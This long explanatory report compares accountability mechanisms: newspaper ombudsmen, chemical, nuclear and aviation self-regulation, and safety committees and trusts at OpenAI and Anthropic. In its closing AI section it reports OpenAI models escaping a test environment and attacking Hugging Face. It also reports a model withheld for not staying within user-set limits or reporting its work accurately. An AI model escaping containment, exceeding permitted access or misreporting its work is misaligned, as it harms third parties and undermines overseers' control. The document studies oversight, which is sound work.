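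Most American newspapers never appointed an ombudsman. In 2000 The Christian Science Monitor counted about 40 ombudsmen in the United States, which had roughly 1,550 daily papers. Nieman Lab reported that by 2021 the Organization of News Ombudsmen, their professional body, listed six American members, four of them in public media.

### Whether online readers can replace an insider

The Post ended the role in 2013, when the contract of its last ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, ran out. The publisher, Katharine Weymouth, replaced him with a "reader representative", a Post employee who had no weekly column and, according to UPI (2013), reported to the editor of the editorial page. Weymouth argued that media writers and readers, through letters and online comments, would continue to hold the Post accountable. Fred Hiatt, the editorial page editor, later put more weight on money. In *Washington Post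 Will Fill Vacant Reader Rep Role, But Not Revive Ombudsman* (2014), he told Media Matters that readers had gained a lot from the ombudsmen. But he said the paper had to make difficult choices, and it already had two reporters covering the media full time and many outside critics.

Arthur Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, made the argument about readers more forcefully when he abolished the public editor in 2017. In a memo quoted by Poynter (2017), he wrote that readers and social media followers had become a watchdog "more vigilant and forceful than one person could ever be". He also thought journalists should answer questions about their work directly, not through an intermediary. The Times set up a Reader Center to respond to complaints and opened nearly all its articles to comments, up from about 10%, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is eliminating the position of public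 editor* (2017).

Sulzberger was right that a large readership can do some of this work better than one person. Among millions of readers, someone will often know more about a subject than the public editor and can point out a mistake within minutes. Public editors themselves relied on such readers. Margaret Sullivan, the fifth public editor, estimated that she received about 500 messages a week, and she also drew on criticism from Twitter.

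However, readers can judge only what a newspaper publishes. Liz Spayd, the last public editor, wrote a column asking whether the Times had been too timid in reporting on possible links between Donald Trump and Russia before the 2016 election. To answer that, she had to examine decisions about unpublished material, which readers could not review from the published articles. Dean Baquet, the executive editor, dismissed the column, saying she had not understood the story.

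Readers also cannot make an editor answer them. Fidalgo found that most complaints to Portuguese ombudsmen mentioned how hard it was to reach anyone responsible at the newspaper or to get a reply. A reader centre may help, but its staff work for the editors and can choose which questions to take up.

Several ombudsmen suspected that the publishers had other motives. Edward Schumacher-Matos, then the ombudsman at the American public radio network NPR, thought the Post's new representative sounded like "a customer relations person" (Poynter, 2013). Pexton had predicted two weeks before he left that the position would disappear. In a column quoted by AJR, he blamed cost-cutting and changes in technology, and thought a financially weaker Post was also more sensitive to criticism. Okrent says his sources at the Times told him that the editors at first wanted to get rid of the public editor and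 Sulzberger refused. He heard that by the time the paper was hiring Spayd, Sulzberger wanted to end the role and the editors felt they could not.

Spayd, a former public editor of the Times, called the role a sign of institutional integrity and thought it had helped the public learn things about the paper that they would not otherwise have known. But she was not sure how much the paper had listened to any of its public editors, and she could not point to a major change their work had produced.

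The contracts for both roles also had a gap, because a fixed term protects the person in the job but does not oblige the newspaper to appoint a successor. The Post waited for Pexton's term to finish before ending the role. The Times dropped its role before Spayd had completed the first year of a two-year term, according to HuffPost.

### Reviewers outside the newsroom

An industry can avoid some of these problems by setting up a reviewer that no single newspaper controls. Sweden's press organisations founded a Press Council in 1916, traditionally chaired by a judge, and added a Press Ombudsman in 1969. When Zagoria visited in 1985, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, the head of the bar association and the chairman of the press groups' joint committee chose the ombudsman together. The ombudsman received complaints first and passed the more serious or hard-to-resolve ones to the council.

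The Swedish council could censure a newspaper and charge it a fee, and newspapers had agreed to print its decisions. This gave it more formal power than an American ombudsman, though it still relied on newspapers to cooperate. Zagoria heard that a paper unhappy with a decision might print it in tiny type where few people would notice. Since 2020 the role has been held by a Media Ombudsman, whose remit extends beyond newspapers.

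The National News Council, founded in the United States in 1973, had ten public members and eight from the press. It could only publicise its findings, not impose penalties. Some major publications refused to cooperate when the council investigated their own stories, and others would not print the results. Some news executives feared that if newspapers ignored the council's recommendations, legislators might make them compulsory. The council closed in 1985.

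Britain's Press Complaints Commission, which newspapers funded, shows how an industry body can approve a false claim. In 2009 the Guardian reported that journalists at the News of the World had hacked into far more people's voicemail than the paper had admitted. The commission had no power to compel witnesses or demand documents. It investigated and concluded that the News of the World had not materially misled it, but withdrew its report in 2011 as evidence of widespread hacking emerged.

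In 2012, a public inquiry led by the judge Brian Leveson recommended that the press set up a new regulator, independent of editors and publishers, and that a separate body check whether the regulator met set standards. Most large newspaper publishers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which replaced the Press Complaints Commission in 2014 and declined to seek that body's approval. IPSO can require a member newspaper to publish a correction, decide where it appears, and fine the newspaper up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings. Membership is voluntary, and the Guardian and the Financial Times did not join.

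In 2019 the *Columbia Journalism Review*, an American magazine about the press, appointed its own public editors for the New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN and MSNBC. The four organisations did not choose or pay these editors and could not dismiss them, but they had not agreed to cooperate either, so the editors had no guaranteed access to staff or records. In the terms used here, they were uninvited critics, despite their title. They could criticise a published article as freely as any public editor, but they would have found it much harder to trace the Miami smuggling story to its source.

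### The CBS News ombudsman

In 2025 the media company Skydance agreed to employ an ombudsman at CBS News for two years to evaluate claims of bias. Skydance needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, to buy Paramount, the parent company of CBS. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, had been investigating a complaint about a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, and Trump had sued Paramount over the same interview. The FCC approved the purchase that July, after Skydance made the commitment, and the ombudsman took up the post the same year.

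Paramount chose Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, as CBS News' ombudsman. AP's *CBS News' new ombudsman has background and duties that differ* noted that he had little background in journalism, had donated to Trump's 2024 campaign and had no public role. Straight Arrow News' *CBS hires conservative ombudsman as part of merger pledge to report bias* reported that he would answer to Paramount's president, Jeff Shell. The two had worked together at the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees broadcasters such as Voice of America.

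By June 2026 Weinstein had made no public statement about the network's coverage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What's he doing?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Two people told the reporters that he had said he was scheduled to work one day a month, though one of them said he also answered queries at other times. Viewers can send him complaints through a website. He takes potential problems to Paramount's executives, who decide whether to raise them with CBS News. When Congressman Jamie Raskin wrote to him about the editing of a Trump interview, Paramount's general counsel answered instead.

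Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, feared that the ombudsman would serve the government. In a post quoted in The A.V. Club's *Paramount taps ex-CEO of conservative think tank to monitor CBS News*, she warned that an "FCC-imposed 'truth' monitor" must not judge whether reporting matched the administration's views. Jeffrey Dvorkin, a former NPR ombudsman who wrote the profession's handbook, objected to the secrecy and asked how an ombudsman who publishes nothing could convey the public's concerns.

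Paramount replied that Weinstein had independently assessed the issues brought to him and had discussed them with executives when appropriate. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true, because they have no findings to judge it by. They also cannot infer much from his silence, because they do not know which complaints he has investigated. In June 2026, an interviewer asked Carr whether Weinstein should look into the complaints of three *60 Minutes* correspondents fired by Bari Weiss, the editor-in-chief of CBS News. "I don't think so," Carr said. The correspondents had accused Weiss of political interference, which CBS News denies.

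### Research on what ombudsmen achieve

Ombudsmen do not agree on what they are for, which makes their success hard to measure. James Ettema and Theodore Glasser surveyed American ombudsmen in 1987 to find out whether they were press critics or public relations staff. By Fidalgo's account, the answers were ambiguous. The ombudsmen rated some typical public relations activities as very important to their work, but when asked directly, they did not see these activities as public relations. North America had only about 40 news ombudsmen at the time, so the survey was small. It also recorded only how ombudsmen saw their job and did not measure what they changed.

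Glasser later argued that ombudsmen criticise individual lapses but seldom question the values of their profession. The Times columns provide some support for this. Sullivan, for example, said she aimed to hold the Times to its own standards, and she criticised it for using anonymous sources far more often than its guidelines allowed. Okrent went further in a column headed "Is the Times a Liberal Newspaper?", which began "Of course it is". He attributed this more to the cultural outlook of New York journalists than to a political agenda.

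An employer can also use the job description to limit what an ombudsman may judge. In 2014 NPR advertised for an ombudsman who would focus on "fact gathering and explanation, not commentary or judgment". MPR News' *Judging NPR* (2014) remarked that this described a public relations job.

*News Ombudsmen in North America* (Nemeth, 2003) studied the efforts of about forty American media organisations, using assessments by ombudsmen, editors, media critics and scholars, and case studies of newspapers including the Post. AJR reported that Nemeth found ombudsmen were widely seen as public relations agents for their employers. This is useful evidence about the role's reputation, but it does not show whether newspapers with ombudsmen make fewer mistakes.

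David Pritchard came closer to testing for an effect in 1993, when he compared journalists at newspapers with and without an ombudsman. According to Fidalgo, Pritchard found no substantial differences in how they approached controversial matters such as newsgathering methods. Journalists at newspapers with an ombudsman did think better of their own newspaper's performance. The ombudsman may not have caused this difference, since newspapers that already care about ethics may be more likely to appoint one. Fidalgo thinks this is usually the case.

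In 2001, Fidalgo surveyed all 457 full-time journalists at the three Portuguese dailies that had an ombudsman, and 250 returned usable answers. Almost all (98%) approved of having an ombudsman, and 65% called their ombudsman's work effective or very effective. Asked what the effect was, 67% chose greater care in journalists' daily work and only 7% chose concrete changes at the newspaper. The third who saw little or no effect most often said that the ombudsman had no real power to make changes. Fidalgo had been the ombudsman at one of the three papers, and journalists who disliked the role may have been less likely to reply.

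Evidence about trust is thinner. Zagoria cites a study by the American Society of Newspaper Editors in which readers found newspapers with ombudsmen more credible. ABA Journal's *Above the Trees* cites a survey by the Organization of News Ombudsmen in which newspapers with an ombudsman faced fewer lawsuits. The newspapers may have differed in other ways, so neither comparison shows that ombudsmen caused the difference. The Organization of News Ombudsmen also had an interest in the result of its survey.

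The number of corrections a newspaper prints is a poor measure of accuracy, because a paper that starts admitting its errors will print more of them even if its reporters have become more careful. The Chicago Tribune, for example, did not routinely correct mistakes until it created a public editor. In the 1980s the ombudsmen of the Seattle Times and the Orange County Register tried a more promising method, sending questionnaires to people mentioned in randomly chosen stories to ask whether the coverage was fair and accurate. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, although people in the news are less neutral than an engineering college. If similar newspapers without an ombudsman had sent the same questionnaires, researchers could have compared the two groups' accuracy directly.

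## Self-policing in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

An ombudsman who finds a mistake can usually do little more than publish it. Companies in industries where mistakes can kill have accepted more demanding checks, though people within the industry often carry them out. American chemical makers adopted a common code and graded themselves on it. Nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The US government lets some Boeing employees approve the company's work on the government's behalf.

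| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power in the 1980s | Boeing's aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Each company inspects itself | The industry's institute, with staff from other power companies | Boeing employees acting for the government |
| What they see | Whatever the company chooses to examine | The plant at work and the managers above it | The design as engineers develop it |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | The company's top executives and its insurer | Boeing, and the government if someone tells it |
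| What follows from a bad result | An offer of help | More inspections, then pressure from the board, the insurer and the regulator | The employee or the government can withhold approval |

### The chemical industry's code

In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The most damaging event was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. In October 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

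The programme had six codes containing over 100 management practices but no targets for results. The code on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It preferred to help slow members and to let chief executives embarrass one another at meetings. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties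 that competitors can impose on each other.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme's gentle approach worked. They used the emissions data that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency to track 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

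Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which companies must report smaller spills. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly relative to their sectors. The slower improvement is less certain, because the result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not sped up improvement.

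The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990. But the members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme began, while the other companies sped up. An observer who looked only at the members' falling emissions could easily have credited the programme with the improvement.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. A company with a bad record could join, gain some protection from critics and make little effort, since outsiders could not easily distinguish it from a conscientious member. They also noted that the programme's purpose was to protect a shared reputation. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, but a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly when other people notice it. Its trade association can therefore help it by improving public opinion without reducing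 the pollution.

Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only toxic emissions, so members could have made greater progress on worker safety or transport.

### Adding outside certification

The association replaced its codes with a management system in 2002 and added a security programme that required third-party verification, according to its vice president for Responsible Care, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required outside certification of the wider programme. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

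The new requirement corrected an obvious weakness, but its effects are hard to find. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* covers 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. It compares the change in accidents at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other companies' plants, and finds no statistically significant effect, on average, on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. A certifier can also confirm that a company has a management system without finding out whether its plants are safe.

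The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2% as more facilities reported them. Like the evidence of the industry's progress in the 1990s, these figures are limited because they include no comparison with companies outside the programme.

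### Inspection by other power companies

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. At an early briefing, an INPO speaker told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that many in the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". Its founders wanted INPO to push power companies to do better than the rules required.

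INPO sends a team, including staff from other power companies, to each plant to watch people work. In the 1980s, the team presented its findings to the company's top executives at the end of the visit, and INPO gave the plant an overall rating, with 5 the lowest. The public did not see the ratings. Because the power companies sponsor INPO collectively, a company with a poor rating could not switch to a more lenient inspector the way a bank could switch credit rating agencies.

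The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO dealt with a company that would not listen. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter in January 1988. Austin, a senior executive at the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive directly that they were worried about supervision, standards and accountability. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and put the plant in the lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 INPO sent a small team to check on progress, and Pate met the chief executive and chief operating officer privately. INPO inspected the plant again that autumn, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

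The regulator, the NRC, was pressing the company at the same time. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for errors by the plant's operators, and one of its senior officials wrote to the company's chairman about their complacency. The NRC's chairman met him privately that November.

None of this was enough. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on duty and told the company's managers, who did not fix the problem. The engineers then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Contractors working on every shift, rather than INPO's visiting inspectors, had therefore prompted the shutdown. Interviewees in the company's internal investigation later alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that operators had played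 video games and held rubber-band fights there.

Even after the shutdown, the executives told the NRC's commissioners in September 1987 that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. The commissioners disagreed, and their chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That month INPO put the plant back in the lowest category. When its inspectors presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about the problems when the company had just reorganised.

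Pate also bypassed the chief executive and went to the company's board. He had briefed a board committee in August 1987, at its request, and in January 1988 he sent the committee's chairman the confidential letter, in which he argued that the shift workers had lost their jobs while nobody at corporate headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He asked that every board member receive a copy and that the company also send copies to the plant's co-owners, the NRC's senior managers and the company's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

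The insurer already had a right to INPO's findings. In 1984 it had asked Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send it every evaluation of the company's nuclear units. An insurer that reads a bad evaluation can charge more or refuse cover, though Pate did not say whether this insurer had done either.

Less than three weeks after Pate's letter, Austin told the NRC that the company's management accepted "full responsibility" for the failure of its earlier programmes. The company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation and was looking for an outsider to lead it. He maintained that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, and some of these changes were already under way. The company also had a more pressing reason to change, because it could not reopen the plant without the NRC's permission. Zech told Congress that the NRC required substantial changes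 at all levels of the company before the plant could reopen.

### The cost of secrecy

Confidential ratings keep the findings from the people who would suffer in an accident. People living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that INPO had given the plant its lowest rating more than a year before the shutdown. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether INPO is too lenient, because they cannot compare its ratings with later events. Pate's letter became public only because the regulator received a copy and later released it.

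Secrecy also has practical advantages. Plant staff may speak more freely to inspectors from another company if their admissions will not appear in the press, and a power company has less reason to dispute criticism that stays private. The public still had some information, because the NRC made its own inspections and published penalties. But executives at Philadelphia Electric spent years dismissing private criticism, and a published rating might have made that harder.

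King and Lenox report that INPO twice made an exception to this confidentiality and gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored INPO therefore risked being reported to the NRC. The sociologist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

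### Boeing employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. In the 1920s, Congress first allowed the government to delegate some of this work. Under rules adopted in 2005, the FAA can delegate such work to a company that has shown competence, integrity and expertise, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. Selected Boeing employees can make findings and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf.

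When unit members do this work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently. But Boeing still employs them, and its managers decide their pay and promotion. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the arrangement. A unit member who doubts a design can therefore face two sets of expectations, and has much more contact with the managers who want the aircraft finished than with the FAA.

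The best argument for delegation is that the company has the expertise. Boeing's engineers know a design from its earliest drafts and can spot a flaw while it is still cheap to fix. An outside inspector who arrives late may see only what the engineers think to show them. To replace Boeing's engineers, the FAA would need to hire many specialists and keep their knowledge current, and it has had trouble retaining enough experienced staff even to oversee Boeing.

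### The approval of the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down in response to faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing had not told airline pilots that the software existed.

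After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Federal guidelines included the assumption that a pilot would respond to the software's error within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had needed about ten seconds in a simulator, with a catastrophic result. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the test, but the committee found it "inconceivable and inexcusable" that Boeing had withheld the information, according to Business Jet Traveler.

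The committee documented several cases in which Boeing employees with delegated authority failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, even though delegation should have made such information easier for the agency to get. In 2016 one of them raised concerns within the company but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. This case supports both sides of the argument about delegation, because an insider noticed a problem that a distant regulator might have missed, but the warning stayed within the company whose product was under review.

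In a 2016 survey that the House Transportation Committee examined, some employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure in their work. The survey recorded their perceptions and cannot establish which approvals, if any, the pressure changed.

The FAA was also at fault. *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (Axios, 2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Ending delegation would not have solved this problem, because those experts already worked for the government. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed to be fixed.

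### Reforms at Boeing and the 2024 expert panel

After the crashes, Boeing tried to make its safety staff more independent. In 2019 it set up a permanent board committee on safety, had all its engineers report up to the chief engineer, and opened a portal for confidential reports. In 2021 it separated the administration of delegated work from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members with concerns about their work.

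Congress had meanwhile ordered an independent review by experts, who read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. They published 27 findings in 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. They had to sign nondisclosure agreements with both Boeing and the FAA, which kept proprietary information out of their report. Some employees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

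The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still punish unit members through their salaries or their place on the furlough list. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested. Others still reported to their old supervisors, although the organisation chart showed new ones. A unit member's company supervisor also took part in the yearly audit of the member's delegated work, and so had influence over both the work and the member's career.

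Many Boeing employees doubted that the company's confidential portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved those reports systematically. Boeing also gave the panel no measurements showing whether its safeguards for unit members' judgement were working.

FAA employees told the FAA panel about cases in which the agency's managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either group. FAA managers could therefore overrule a unit member who had resisted pressure inside Boeing.

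The panel wanted Boeing to recruit and keep more unit members, because experienced people were leaving and their replacements would take a long time to train. It did not recommend ending delegation. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations (44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both), according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA was tracking the completion of each.

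### Why INPO was stronger

INPO, in the nuclear industry, apparently did better than Responsible Care, in the chemical industry. Both industries organised themselves after a disaster had damaged every company's standing, so a shared reputation does not explain why INPO did better. The clearer difference is that INPO's inspectors came from outside the plant and reported to its top executives, while chemical companies assessed themselves. If a company still did not fix its problems, INPO could also go to people who controlled something the company needed, such as its insurance or its licence to operate.

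A powerful regulator is not enough by itself, since Boeing had one too. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom and rejected the executives' account of what had gone wrong, whereas FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own experts. Unlike INPO's inspectors, the members of Boeing's unit also depended for their careers on the company they inspected, so they had the same incentive to be lenient as other employees who review their own company's claims.

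King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", people who have enough access to judge a company and are independent enough to punish it. In his later account for the Tuck School of Business, King added that successful programmes have ways to revise their rules as they grow. Outside certification of Responsible Care provided some of that access and independence, but it had no measurable effect on accidents. This is a reason to doubt that an outside check is sufficient without consequences for a bad result.

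Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these three differ in other ways. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so a power company could admit a weakness to its peers without losing customers to them. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely. The evidence is stronger for Responsible Care than for the other two schemes, because researchers compared its members with similar companies. Nobody could observe what would have happened at Peach Bottom without INPO or to the 737 MAX without delegation.

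## Safety committees, trusts and reporting channels inside AI companies

The Boeing employees who approve aircraft on the government's behalf still answer to the company's managers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over safety to people who do not report to the chief executive. Google DeepMind relies on councils led by its own executives.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | What it can do | Known uses |
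|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Everything the commercial company's directors regularly receive, through its chair | Require safeguards or halt a release | Two formal requests to delay models |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic at first, now the trustees | The evidence behind major release decisions, under Anthropic's 2024 policy | Elect directors; request an outside review of a risk report | Appointments to the board |
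| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google DeepMind | Plans for handling models that reach a danger threshold | Review and approve those plans | Little public evidence |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024 and gave it power only to make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, so six of the nine worked at OpenAI. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days.

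That September the committee became an independent body of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. The following February, OpenAI (2025) confirmed in a summary of its voluntary commitments that the committee could hold back a release until safety concerns were resolved.

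The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) that its nonprofit parent would still control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, reviewed the plan and agreed not to object after OpenAI made several commitments.

The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) keeps OpenAI's safety committee within the nonprofit and promises it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the commercial company, but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's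 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests on matters of safety and security.

The publisher of the New York Times could abolish the public editor with a memo, but OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to its safety committee's authority, and neither OpenAI nor the state can end their agreement alone. However, the approval right rests on a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI has not published that contract, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security".

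The committee is also less separate from the company than its position in the nonprofit suggests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, counted ten directors of the nonprofit in September 2026, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including several who ran businesses that were OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had staff to help oversee the company.

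Later that month Paul Christiano joined the committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then tested AI models for the US government. The Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so it now has a second director who is not a member of that board. The Delaware agreement required this within a year. Christiano kept his government post, but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

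A day after his appointment, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A member willing to say this publicly is probably willing to criticize the company, but his standard is hard to apply to a committee that meets in private.

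### Two delays and an attack during testing

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. This is the best evidence that the committee uses its power, because Kolter was under oath and described specific actions. The public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

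A count of delays would not show how good the committee is. Suppose a committee approves every true safety claim and objects to 9% of all the claims it reviews. If 90% of the claims are true, it catches nine in ten of the false ones, and a claim that passes is true 99% of the time. If only 70% are true, it catches three in ten of the false ones, and a claim that passes is true 77% of the time. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need the committee's reasons and some way to learn later whether it had been right.

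Criticism of the committee has the same problem. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an opinion article by a member of Meta's Oversight Board, criticizes the committee for not stopping OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that harm to users' mental health is within the committee's remit. But the committee's decisions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it objected, asked for changes or found the features acceptable.

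In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An account by the campaign Not For Private Gain, based on OpenAI's disclosures, describes several points at which someone could have intervened. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told OpenAI's safety committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

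The committee could not have prevented this attack by halting a release, because the attack happened during testing. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so it could presumably have demanded tighter controls on the tests. But to do that in time, it would have needed to hear within days about a problem that OpenAI's own staff had underestimated.

OpenAI later slowed its own work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the first pause in August. OpenAI wrote that many projects would stay on hold until they met stricter security standards because "we have determined" that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities. It did not say in that passage who had made the determination.

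In September the company decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set and for reporting its work to them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and mentions no role for the committee. The committee may have insisted on these steps, approved them or only been informed. Outsiders can't tell which from these explanations, so they should not treat the pauses as evidence for or against the committee's effectiveness.

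### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and chose the first trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of them. The trustees now choose their successors. By Anthropic's account, the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, rising in stages to a majority. The Trust appointed the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

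This power is less direct than that of OpenAI's committee, because trustees who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or, over time, replace them. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong, but it means the Trust's authority depends partly on the investors whose interests it might have to oppose.

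Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, decided whether to go ahead with important releases. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before the release.

The trustees can also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not done so for the August 2026 report and should at least do so next time.

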